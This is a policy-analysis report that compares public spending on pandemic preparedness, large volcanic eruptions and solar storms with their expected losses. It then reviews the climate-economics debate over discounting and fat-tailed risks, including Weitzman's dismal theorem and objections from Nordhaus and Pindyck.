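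Congress refused to fund the White House's pandemic preparedness plan. The White House wanted at least $15 billion for it in a budget bill, but the version that became law in August 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act, contained nothing for the plan. A second request, for $88.2 billion over five years, also failed. In December 2022 Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness without funding the programme it was supposed to run. The administration later used $5 billion left over from the Covid-19 response for better coronavirus vaccines.

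| Event | Request | What Congress provided |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | $135 million | $135 million |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Almost $6 billion over ten years | $5.6 billion |
| Avian flu, 2005 | $7.1 billion | $6.1 billion |
| Ebola, 2014 | $6.2 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Covid-19, plan of 2021 | $65.3 billion over seven to ten years | Nothing for the plan itself |

The usual account, in which governments panic during an outbreak and forget afterwards, fits the first four rows better than the last. In 2021 nobody had forgotten Covid-19, but any one of several other problems could have been enough to defeat the plan. It was about ten times larger than any earlier request and would have funded permanent capacity, when Congress had already spent trillions of dollars responding to Covid-19. It also had to compete with everything else in a bill that only one party supported.

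The way Congress provides emergency money also helps to explain the bursts. Emergency appropriations generally don't count towards the limits on ordinary spending, so legislators don't have to cut anything else to fund them. But the money expires. A laboratory that opens with it needs money from the regular budget a few years later, when it competes with every other programme and there is no outbreak to justify the spending.

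### International funds

Governments also provide less international funding for preparedness than experts say is necessary. In March 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank estimated that preparing the world for pandemics would cost $31.1 billion a year, including $10.5 billion in new international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, opened that September to fill part of this $10.5 billion gap with grants for surveillance, laboratories and health workers in poorer countries. By the end of 2024 governments and foundations had pledged about $3 billion in total, enough to cover the gap for three and a half months.

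The estimate of need listed the cost of each item but not how much each would reduce the risk. Donors who wanted to give a tenth of the total could not tell from it which items to fund.

Governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in January 2017, after the Ebola epidemic had shown that promising vaccines could sit unfinished for years. CEPI pays for vaccines against diseases that offer companies little profit. It sought $3.5 billion for 2022 to 2026, and a summit in London in March 2022 raised about $1.5 billion.

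CEPI is now raising money for 2027 to 2031. In September 2026 Norway promised $106 million and Britain up to $134 million, while Ethiopia agreed to continue its support, according to CEPI (2026). The three pledges total up to $240 million, or $48 million a year. Britain's pledge of up to £100 million is more than a third below the £160 million it promised in 2022.

These pledges came during an Ebola epidemic. By 13 September, the Bundibugyo type of the virus, which had no licensed vaccine, had caused more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths, mainly in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (CEPI, *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling*, 2026). Britain was also spending £78 million on the response to this one outbreak (*UK Pledges Up to £100 Million to CEPI*, 2026). Its support for CEPI averages at most £20 million a year for all epidemic diseases.

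### Do voters reward prevention?

Politicians might neglect preparedness because it wins them no votes. The best-known test of this idea is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which combined data on voting, federal spending and disaster damage in American counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. In an average year, the government spent $3.05 billion on relief after disasters, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and $195 million on preparedness, such as flood control.

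Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time and controlled for whatever affected the whole country in a given election. When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Voters rewarded relief payments to individuals but not shared benefits such as debris removal. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even for projects that started and finished within one presidential term.

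The second part of the study estimated what preparedness was worth. In counties where preparedness spending was 1% higher over two election cycles, damage in the next cycle was 0.105% lower. Average damage was $47 billion per cycle and average preparedness spending over two cycles was $670 million, so

(0.105% × $47 billion) ÷ (1% × $670 million) = about $7.37 saved per dollar

Some of the protection lasts beyond one cycle. Healy and Malhotra assumed that it declines by 6% a year and applied a 4% discount rate, which brings the total to about $15 per dollar spent. The estimate for a single cycle has a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13, based on its standard error. Even the low end is above break-even, but the estimate is an average for past projects, and the next project may be worth less.

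The result on votes is also less certain than it looks. The study measures the effect of a percentage increase in spending, and a 1% increase in preparedness spending cost only about a sixteenth as much as a 1% increase in relief spending. At the top of the 95% range for the effect of preparedness, the calculation that gives $27,000 per vote for relief gives about $11,500 for preparedness. The most likely effect of preparedness is still zero or slightly negative, but the data do not rule out that it wins at least as many votes per dollar as relief.

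Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, reject the idea that voters do not care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government favored prevention. Most people in both groups also said that too little had been spent on pandemic preparations in the years before Covid-19.

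Gilens and colleagues then asked people about an imaginary governor running for re-election. Some versions of the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and others had not. Spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with spending on prevention and by 1.5 with spending on relief.

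Actual referendum results provide some support, though not much. Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums since 1990 that legislatures had called solely on preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with the roughly eight expected from the 75% approval rate for all referendums called by legislatures.

The two studies can be reconciled. The survey told people what the governor had done, whereas real voters may never hear that a county has strengthened its levees, though they can easily tell who sent them a relief cheque. Gilens and colleagues accept that lack of information could explain the earlier result, and they cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. If so, politicians neglect prevention partly because they misjudge voters, and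 then do too little to publicise the prevention they do fund.

The surveys also contain weak evidence of forgetting. Support for spending more on prevention fell by 6.6 points between 2021 and 2023, over twice the fall for relief, but it remained high, and the samples were not random. Neither study is mainly about pandemics. Healy and Malhotra's data come mostly from floods, storms and crop losses, which strike particular counties, while protection against a pandemic has no local beneficiaries until the outbreak arrives.

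### What security and industry added

Preparedness was better funded when it had supporters who didn't depend on voters noticing it. After 2001 the national security agencies supported it, and BioShield gave companies a direct interest in its budget. The money went to a purpose that already had powerful supporters, much as Casey Dreier found that asteroid budgets grew when the work served some other goal of NASA or Congress.

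Political support also influenced what the US government bought. In March 2021, Chris Hamby and Sheryl Gay Stolberg reported in *The New York Times* that for most of the previous decade, nearly half of the yearly budget of the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medical supplies, had gone to anthrax vaccine from one company, Emergent BioSolutions. The stockpile had not replaced most of the masks it handed out in the 2009 influenza pandemic, and it ran short when Covid-19 arrived. That division of the budget would have been hard to justify by expected losses, because anthrax does not spread from person to person. But the chance of a deliberate attack is too uncertain to call the purchases plainly wrong.

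The 2021 plan is the clearest attempt to base a pandemic budget on an estimate of expected loss, and it failed. An earlier case got a little further. In September 2019 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that an influenza pandemic could cost the United States between $413 billion and $3.79 trillion, and it argued for faster ways of making vaccine. President Trump signed an order to modernise flu vaccines the same week. The order set up a task force and told agencies to estimate what the work would cost, but it provided no money, and Covid-19 arrived within months. The estimate supported a policy that officials were already preparing, and there is no sign that it changed a budget.

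### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The latest American cuts came after avian flu had spread through the country's dairy herds and infected about 70 people, so they don't look like ordinary neglect in quiet years. In May 2025 the health department cancelled awards to Moderna worth up to $766 million for vaccines against pandemic influenza, including H5N1. In August it ended 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines carry genetic instructions for making part of a virus, and manufacturers can adapt them to a new virus faster than vaccines grown in eggs.

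The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against infections such as Covid-19 and flu. The dispute was over whether the technology works and is safe, so a larger estimate of the expected loss would not have settled it. The government's own loss of confidence in 2025 revived a credibility problem from 1976, when the public lost confidence in a vaccine that the government was promoting.

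The United States also left WHO in January 2026. President Trump had given notice a year earlier, citing the organisation's handling of Covid-19 and what he considered unfairly high American payments. WHO cut its planned core budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

The administration can withhold money even after Congress has appropriated it. It did so with the 2025 and 2026 funding for Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. According to Gavi, the government has since announced that it intends to release the $600 million. Even if all the money eventually arrives, the delay is a setback for an organisation that has to plan vaccine purchases years ahead.

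In February 2025 the British government decided to cut foreign aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for a larger military budget. Security concerns had helped justify spending on preparedness after 2001, but here military spending competed with preparedness for the same money.

Loans may replace some of the lost grants. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Development Banks To Become 'Major Funding Source' As Aid Recedes*, reports that experts expect development banks to become the main outside source of money for national health systems, and that critics worry about the debt. Loans also suit preparedness badly because a country that detects an outbreak early protects other countries as well as itself, but would have to repay the whole loan alone.

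Governments have continued to promise more spending on pandemic preparedness. At a United Nations meeting in September 2026, they stressed the need for sustained investment, according to WHO's *World leaders renew commitment to protect the world from future pandemics* (2026). Their main achievement since Covid-19 is the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that WHO's member states adopted on 20 May 2025. It obliges countries to maintain or increase preparedness spending as necessary and within their means, but it sets no amounts.

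The WHO Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force, because countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the proposed system, countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic data. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO in a pandemic, donating at least half of that. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that in September 2026 negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, what a country must do when it detects one, and which laboratories and databases may take part. They had meant to finish by May 2026. The new target is the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). After that, 60 countries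 must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

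## Large volcanic eruptions and solar storms: how two other natural hazards have fared

Large volcanic eruptions and extreme solar storms are a good test of whether governments spend more on hazards with higher expected losses. Published estimates of the yearly loss from each are well above those for undiscovered asteroids. A government that allocated its budget by expected loss would therefore spend more on either of them than on asteroids.

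### How an eruption the size of Tambora causes famine

Mount Tambora in Indonesia erupted in April 1815. The eruption ranks 7 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, a scale of 0 to 8 on which each of the upper steps means roughly ten times more ejected material. It killed about 100,000 people in the region, and its sulfur caused harm on other continents. An explosive eruption throws sulfurous gas into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. There the gas turns into tiny droplets called sulfate aerosols, which spread around the globe and reflect sunlight for several years. The resulting cooling reduces rainfall, especially in monsoon regions.

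Climate models suggest that land was on average 1.9 °C cooler in June 1816, the year after Tambora erupted, according to *Global tree growth resilience to cold extremes following the Tambora volcanic eruption*. Crops failed on several continents and food prices rose. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* describes the famine and epidemics that followed in Europe, the United States and China. The worldwide death toll is hard to establish because many places kept no records. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* found signs of a changed climate in Tasmania and New Zealand, but only Tasmania had records of damaged crops.

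### The chance of another one

Some of the sulfate from such eruptions settles on the polar ice sheets, where later snow buries it. Lin, Svensson and colleagues, in *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism*, measured it in three ice cores from Greenland and three from Antarctica, for the period from 60,000 to 9,000 years ago. They listed 85 eruptions that left sulfate at both poles and estimated that 69 of them had a stronger effect on the climate than Tambora. For 8,000 of those years they could not match the two sets of cores, which leaves 43,000 years:

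69 ÷ 43 = 1.6 eruptions per thousand years

That is one every 625 years, or about a 15% chance per century, which people usually round to one in six. Other records give different rates.

| Record | Eruptions like Tambora or larger, per thousand years | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanic deposits on land, last 125,000 years | 0.3 | 3% |
| One Antarctic ice core, since the last ice age | About 1 | 10% |
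| Six ice cores, 60,000 to 9,000 years ago | 1.6 | 15% |
| Ice cores from both poles, last 2,500 years | 2 | 18% |

The lowest figure is probably too low, because erosion and later eruptions hide old deposits. It is also based on the volume of erupted material, whereas ice cores record the sulfur that cools the climate. But estimates of how much sulfate a single eruption left in an ice core can be off by 26% to 40%. Sulfur from Iceland can also reach Greenland through the lower atmosphere, which makes an eruption seem to have affected the world's climate more than it did. Lin and colleagues think this happened with the largest deposit in their record.

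### Cassidy and Mani's comparison with asteroids

In an August 2022 *Nature* article, *Huge volcanic eruptions*, the volcanologists Mike Cassidy and Lara Mani used the one-in-six estimate to argue that governments were neglecting the risk of large eruptions. According to the University of Cambridge's account of the article, an eruption of this size would affect the climate about as much as an asteroid one kilometre across, and is hundreds of times more likely than an asteroid or comet collision. Asteroid work receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while volcanoes have no comparable programme. The world has eight times as many people as in 1815 and over forty times as much trade, so Cassidy and Mani expect a large eruption to cost trillions of dollars.

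Their claim about probability is sound. By NASA's 2003 formula, an asteroid larger than one kilometre hits Earth about once in 600,000 years, which makes an eruption like Tambora nearly 1,000 times more likely. Even at the lowest eruption rate in the table, the eruption is about 180 times more likely. Astronomers have since found most of the large asteroids and ruled out an impact by them in the near future, so the true gap is wider.

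It is less clear that the two events would do similar harm. NASA's team assumed that an asteroid 1.6 kilometres across would kill 10% of humanity, and Tambora killed a far smaller share. But the argument doesn't depend on equal harm. An eruption that kills 100,000 people once in 625 years causes 160 expected deaths a year, close to the 180 that NASA's 2017 team attributed to undiscovered asteroids. Multiplying by eight for population growth gives 1,280 a year, or 240 at the lowest rate in the table. Evacuation would reduce these deaths, but the figures also leave out famine on other continents.

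Cassidy and Mani proposed funding better monitoring and searches of lake and seabed sediments. Geologists know which volcano was responsible for only a handful of the 97 largest eruptions of the past 60,000 years, and the sediments would show where the danger is. Only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby, and volcanologists have asked for a dedicated monitoring satellite for more than twenty years. Cassidy and Mani also wanted research on removing aerosols from the stratosphere and on making magma less explosive.

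Little new money has followed. The European Research Council had already committed to funding one project on magma until 2026. Cassidy and Mani founded a charity, the Global Volcano Risk Alliance, and registered it in Britain in February 2025 (Charity Commission, *Global Volcano Risk Alliance*). In *Introducing*, a post announcing the charity, Cassidy said it had raised over £92,000 in money and services. It was seeking £85,400 for 2026, including £35,000 for lessons on preparedness in Indonesian schools.

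National observatories spend far more than this, but mainly to protect people who live near volcanoes. The largest American one belongs to the US Geological Survey. *The President's FY27 Budget Request* (Schwing, 2026) reports that the White House's request for 2027 would cut that agency's whole budget by 37%. WMO's *Advancing Early Warnings for Volcanic Hazards* reports that participants at a workshop in Geneva called for secure financing and a stronger voice for volcanology at the United Nations.

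### How a solar storm damages a power grid

The Sun sometimes throws out a huge cloud of magnetised gas, called a coronal mass ejection. If the cloud hits Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field, and the changing magnetic field induces an electric field in the ground. The electric field drives currents through long transmission lines, and these currents enter and leave the lines through transformers connected to the ground. The effect is strongest where the rock underneath conducts electricity poorly.

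Grid current alternates at 50 or 60 cycles a second, but the induced current varies so slowly that it acts like direct current. It magnetises a transformer's iron core in one direction, so the core saturates during half of each cycle. Magnetic flux then leaks out of the core and heats the windings and other metal parts, which can ruin the transformer. Saturated transformers also draw extra reactive power, which grids need to maintain voltage. If many do this at once, the voltage can collapse and cause a blackout.

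In March 1989 a solar storm brought down Quebec's grid in about ninety seconds and left six million people without power for nine hours, as Verma, Bor and colleagues (2026) recount in *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid*. The most intense storm on record is the Carrington event of 1859, when telegraph operators around the world reported sparks from their equipment. Nobody knows what a storm of that size would do to a modern grid. If a grid shuts down without damage, operators can usually restart it within hours or days. In 2014 the US Department of Energy found that replacing a ruined transformer took 5 to 16 months.

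### Estimates of probability and cost

Riley and Love (2017), in *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, estimated the chance of a storm at least as large as the Carrington event within ten years. A power law, which has a fat tail, gave 10.3%, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 18.7%. A lognormal curve, which has a thinner tail, gave 3.0%, with an interval of 0.6% to 9.0%. These estimates correspond to one such storm about every 90 years and every 330 years, respectively. As with pandemics, the result depends on the shape of the curve in the range where there are almost no data.

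The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also struggled with this. Its researcher had criticised an often quoted estimate of 12% per decade as "an unrepresentative extrapolation from history". In *Updating my risk estimate for the geomagnetic big one*, the same researcher raised the upper bound of Coefficient Giving's own 95% interval from 4.0% to 11.6%, close to the 12% estimate.

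Cost estimates vary even more, mostly because they assume blackouts of different lengths. The first row of the next table comes from a 2008 report by the National Research Council, quoted in *Socio-economic hazards and impacts of space weather* (2015). The other rows appear in Oughton, Renton and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions*, and in Oughton, Bor and colleagues (2024), *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*.

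| Scenario | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Severe storm, with 4 to 10 years to recover | $1 trillion to $2 trillion in the first year, United States |
| Loss of 10% of electricity in the worst-hit regions, with a year to replace transformers | $2.4 trillion to $3.4 trillion, world |
| Blackout affecting 8% to 66% of Americans | $6.2 billion to $41.5 billion a day, United States |
| Three-day blackout in major European cities | €5.7 billion |
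| Overheated transformers only, in a storm that happens once in 250 years | $2.04 billion a day, United States |

Oughton, Renton and colleagues find the lower estimates more realistic. Operators or automatic protective devices would switch equipment off before the current destroyed it, so restoring power would take days instead of years. The estimate of $2.04 billion a day, which a later version of the work lowers to $1.81 billion, comes from a model of the American grid and leaves out voltage collapse. Even at $2.04 billion a day, a year without power in the affected areas would cost more than $700 billion. The main uncertainty is therefore how many transformers would fail and how quickly utilities could work around them.

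The evidence that protection works is better for solar storms than for volcanoes. In May 2024, during the strongest storm in about twenty years, New Zealand's grid operator, Transpower, followed a prepared plan and disconnected some of its lines. The induced current peaked at 113 amperes, and calculations suggest it would otherwise have reached at least 200. Oughton, Renton and colleagues estimate that such operating plans avoid up to NZ$330 of losses per dollar spent, and that devices that block the current avoid up to NZ$34.40.

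Those returns apply only if an extreme storm occurs, so they have to be multiplied by its probability. At 3% per decade, the best operating plan returns about ten dollars per dollar over ten years, while the blocking devices only break even, though they do better if they last longer. The choice of plan also matters. When Verma and colleagues tested three methods of deciding which parts of Virginia's grid to disconnect, only one was worth its cost in all twelve storms they modelled.

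*Preparing for the Next Carrington* (2026) cites an estimate that better forecasting and a stronger grid would reduce Britain's loss in a once-in-a-century solar storm from £15.9 billion to £0.9 billion. The protection would therefore be worth about £150 million a year on average.

### A law for forecasters and a standard for utilities

President Trump signed the main American law on solar storms, the PROSWIFT Act, on 21 October 2020. It divided research, forecasting and response among six agencies and required the White House science office to coordinate them, according to the American Institute of Physics summary *PROSWIFT Act*. Like the asteroid act of 2005, it assigned tasks but left funding to yearly appropriations. Trump (2020) complained in a signing statement that the act did nothing to make critical infrastructure more resilient, so the country would remain vulnerable however accurate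 the forecasts became.

Protecting the grid is mostly up to the companies that own it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes standards for the industry, requires them to check their grids against a benchmark solar storm. If the induced current in a large transformer would reach 75 amperes per phase, the owner has to assess whether the transformer would overheat. Utilities pay for this work and generally recover the cost from their customers, so it does not appear in the federal budget.

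A utility would have reason to spend too little without such a rule, because others bear most of the damage. The 1989 blackout cost Hydro-Québec about $13 million, while a 1990 assessment put the cost of a similar blackout in the northeastern United States at $3 billion to $6 billion. In the model behind the $41.5 billion estimate, about half of the losses occur outside the blackout area, through supply chains.

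Federal money goes mainly to research and forecasting. NASA's heliophysics division, which studies the Sun and its effects on Earth, received $874.8 million for 2026. For 2027, the White House has asked for $419.6 million and the House Appropriations Committee has proposed $625 million, according to *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026). Schwing, a retired federal scientist who opposes the cuts, writes that the White House request would cancel most of NASA's space weather research. The same request would raise the budget of the National Weather Service, which issues the forecasts, from $1.46 billion to $1.54 billion.

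### Expected loss and spending compared

In *Counting the economic cost*, the insurance market Lloyd's used similar methods to estimate the losses from a large eruption and an extreme solar storm. It put the average loss over five years at $1.6 trillion for the eruption and $2.4 trillion for the storm, and the expected losses at $14 billion and $17 billion. Lloyd's defines the probability as the chance over five years but calls the expected loss an "average annual loss", so the table gives both readings.

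| Hazard | Expected loss per year | Spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | $757 million, including deaths (rough estimate) | About $340 million at NASA in 2026 (**well measured**) |
| Large eruptions | $2.8 billion or $14 billion, lost output only (poorly measured) | No known total (not measured) |
| Solar storms | $3.4 billion or $17 billion, lost output only (poorly measured) | $875 million at NASA in 2026 for all research on the Sun (**well measured**); spending by utilities unknown |

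The estimates for eruptions and storms leave out deaths, so the true gap between these hazards and asteroids is probably larger. Lloyd's included a volcanic winter only in its most extreme eruption scenario of three, a $4.8 trillion loss. Past losses are a poor check on these estimates. Eruptions cost about $1 billion a year on average, according to the University of Geneva, but no eruption since Tambora in 1815 has been as large.

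NASA spends about 45 cents on asteroids for each dollar of expected loss. For solar storms it spends at most 26 cents, counting all of its research on the Sun as protection. Spending doesn't rise in proportion to expected loss, though NASA's asteroid budget is unusually high while it pays for a telescope. At the $81 million planned for 2028, asteroid spending would be 11 cents per dollar of expected loss. Unequal spending doesn't prove that the money is misallocated, since that depends on how much risk the next dollar would remove.

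### Why the funding differs

People can in principle stop an asteroid, but they can only prepare for an eruption or a solar storm. This probably makes asteroid defence easier to promote, but it explains little of the difference in funding. NASA began searching for asteroids in 1998, more than twenty years before anyone tested deflection, and grid operators can prevent much of the damage from a solar storm.

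Progress in finding asteroids is easy to measure, and Congress wrote a target of 90% into law. Volcanologists could set similar targets, such as the share of dangerous volcanoes with a seismometer, but no government has adopted and funded one. Even for asteroids, the funding came years after the target. A target seems to help an agency justify its spending once it has a budget, but does not seem to be enough to secure a budget.

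Recent events don't explain the difference either. The Tonga eruption of January 2022 was the largest ever recorded with instruments, and Cassidy and Mani called it a wake-up call, yet no programme followed. Two years after the storm of May 2024, the White House proposed to halve NASA's budget for studying the Sun. Both events did limited damage, which may be why they had less effect on spending than the outbreaks that led to pandemic funding.

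The evidence best supports the explanation that a hazard needs an organisation responsible for it. NASA is responsible for asteroids and has had a separate budget line for them since 2018. By contrast, *Assessing systemic risk response to globally disruptive volcanic eruptions* reports that researchers were still asking UN agencies who would be responsible for coordinating the response to such an eruption. Cassidy writes that many volcanologists wanted to work on the problem after 2022 but had no organisation to do it through. New Zealand's success with solar storms also fits this explanation, because a single company owns and operates the national grid and could act on its own plan.

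Making an agency responsible for a hazard is not enough to secure funding, however. NASA was responsible for finding asteroids throughout the 2000s, but its budget for the task stayed tiny until the work also served other goals. Solar research similarly has a large budget because scientists want to understand the Sun, so it is vulnerable when the White House cuts science spending. Three hazards are also too few to separate the explanations completely, because asteroid defence combines a responsible agency, a countable target and a way to prevent the disaster.

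## Climate change: what to pay when the worst outcomes dominate the sum

Analysts of asteroids and pandemics disagree about the numbers, but they agree on multiplying probability by damage. Economists studying climate change argued first about the discount rate, and then about whether multiplying probability by damage can guide spending at all. The second dispute was about the small chance that greenhouse gases will warm the world far more than expected, perhaps by 10°C.

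### Stern against Nordhaus

The Stern Review (2006), which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government, called for early and deep cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus of Yale University, who built the well-known DICE model of the climate and the economy, favoured modest cuts that would tighten over the decades. Much of the disagreement came from the discount rate. *The Nordhaus Racket* (2018), a hostile account of Nordhaus's position, puts Stern's rate at 1.4% and Nordhaus's at 6%. A loss of $1 trillion in 100 years is then worth

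Stern: $1 trillion ÷ 1.014^100 = $249 billion today

Nordhaus: $1 trillion ÷ 1.06^100 = $2.9 billion today

Stern would pay up to about 85 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same loss, and over 7,000 times as much if the loss is 200 years away.

Both economists used the same formula for the rate:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is the yearly rate at which people's wellbeing is discounted merely because they live later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Stern set δ close to zero on ethical grounds and η at 1, so his discount rate was close to the growth rate. Nordhaus objected that this was well below the market return on capital, according to *Discounting Nordhaus*. The market return matters because it is what the money could earn elsewhere, but no market reveals what people two centuries from now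 would pay.

Uncertainty about the right discount rate favours using one closer to the lower estimate. If 1.4% and 6% are equally likely to be correct, the expected present value of the trillion dollars is $126 billion, the same as if it were discounted at about 2.1%. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman had worked on this effect, but came to think that the discount rate mattered less than the worst possible outcomes.

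### How an expected loss becomes infinite

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called the main result the "dismal theorem". It starts from utility, the economist's measure of how well off people are. Losing a dollar hurts a poor person more than a rich one, so utility falls faster and faster as consumption shrinks. If C is consumption, with today's level set at 1, the usual formula is

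U = C^(1−η) ÷ (1−η)

The η is the same as in the discount rate, and here it also measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, a common choice, U is −1/C. If consumption starts at 1, halving it lowers utility from −1 to −2, and cutting it to a hundredth lowers utility to −100. As consumption approaches zero, utility falls without limit.

The theorem also requires a fat tail, which comes from uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, which has thin tails. Analysts have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of studies. When they average over all the widths that fit the evidence, they get a curve called Student's t, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. More evidence makes the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them as thin as the normal distribution's, because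 extreme events hardly ever appear in the data.

The next table shows the loss of utility multiplied by its probability for two invented risks. Both have a 1% chance of cutting consumption to a tenth.

| Consumption left | Loss of utility | Thin tail: probability | Thin tail: expected loss | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 |
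| 1 in 100 | 99 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 6,400 | 0.015 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 1 in 10 billion | Almost 0 | 1 in 73,000 | 0.014 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 1 in 410,000 | 0.024 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 1 in 1.6 million | 0.064 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 1 in 4.7 million | 0.21 |
| All rows, continued for ever | | | 0.091 | | Infinite |

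With the fat tail, the expected loss per row falls at first but soon starts to grow, because each further row multiplies the loss of utility by ten while the probability falls more and more slowly. The total therefore has no finite value. An analyst who stopped after three rows might miss this and think that the rest hardly mattered.

Strictly speaking, Weitzman's theorem is about the value of one extra unit of future consumption, which becomes infinite for the same reason. Taken literally, it implies that society should give up nearly all its income to reduce emissions, but Weitzman did not recommend that. He meant the theorem to show that a benefit-cost analysis that ignores unlikely catastrophes can be badly wrong.

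### How fat the climate's tail might be

Weitzman applied the idea to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gave a best estimate of 3°C and could not rule out values well above 4.5°C. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) fits two curves that agree up to 4.5°C.

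| Climate sensitivity of at least | Thin-tailed (normal) | Fat-tailed (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| 10°C | 7 in 10 million | 1.4% |
| 12°C | 3 in 10 billion | 0.8% |

At 10°C the two curves differ by a factor of 20,000, and no observation can show which is right. In 2021, with better evidence, the IPCC judged it at least 90% likely that climate sensitivity lies between 2°C and 5°C, so a 15% chance of 4.5°C or more now looks too high. The newer estimate makes the tail smaller but doesn't determine its shape.

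Damage is at least as uncertain. DICE's damage formula, which Nordhaus fitted to small amounts of warming, implies that 10°C would cost 19% of world output. If output grows by 2% a year for two centuries, that loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. Weitzman found this hard to believe, since physiological research suggests that warming of 11°C to 12°C would expose more than half of today's population to occasional heat that kills within hours. He acknowledged that Nordhaus had never meant the formula to apply at such temperatures.

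### A cap based on the value of a statistical life

To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a floor under consumption, below which people die and things cannot get any worse. The floor comes from the value of a statistical life (VSL). If λ is the VSL divided by a year's consumption per person, then with η = 2 the floor is

lowest possible consumption = 1 ÷ (1 + λ)

Weitzman took λ to be about 100 for an individual life, which sets the floor at roughly 1% of today's consumption. But the loss here is civilisation, or perhaps life on Earth, so Weitzman thought λ should be much higher, though he did not know how high. At λ = 1,000, the floor is 0.1%.

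If a disaster with probability q would push everyone to the floor, the most that society should pay to remove the risk is

share of consumption = qλ ÷ (1 + qλ)

| Probability of the disaster | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |

Weitzman gives 83% for a probability of 0.5%, and the other entries follow from the same formula. All are finite, but a tenfold change in λ can turn an affordable programme into one that would take a third of all consumption. Nobody has measured the value of a statistical civilisation, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could.

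The table of invented risks shows the same problem. With the fat tail, the expected loss depends heavily on an arbitrary choice about how much consumption the worst case leaves. It is 0.11 if the worst case leaves a hundredth and 0.42 if it leaves a millionth. With the thin tail, the expected loss is 0.091 whatever the choice.

### Objections to the theorem

Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and he developed the objections in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). One condition is that utility falls to minus infinity. If it did, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, but real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much.

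In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), MIT economist Robert Pindyck agreed that an extra dollar can be extremely, but not infinitely, valuable to the destitute. He then showed that if that value has a limit, a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one. The next table applies his formulas to two distributions that both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. The entries are the average value of an extra dollar of consumption, where 1 is its value in a world without warming.

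| Warming at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

The thin-tailed curve gives the higher value in the first row because it makes moderately high temperatures more likely. It puts the chance of exceeding 3°C at 22%, compared with 16% for the fat-tailed curve. Pindyck concluded that both the whole distribution and the harm at each temperature matter.

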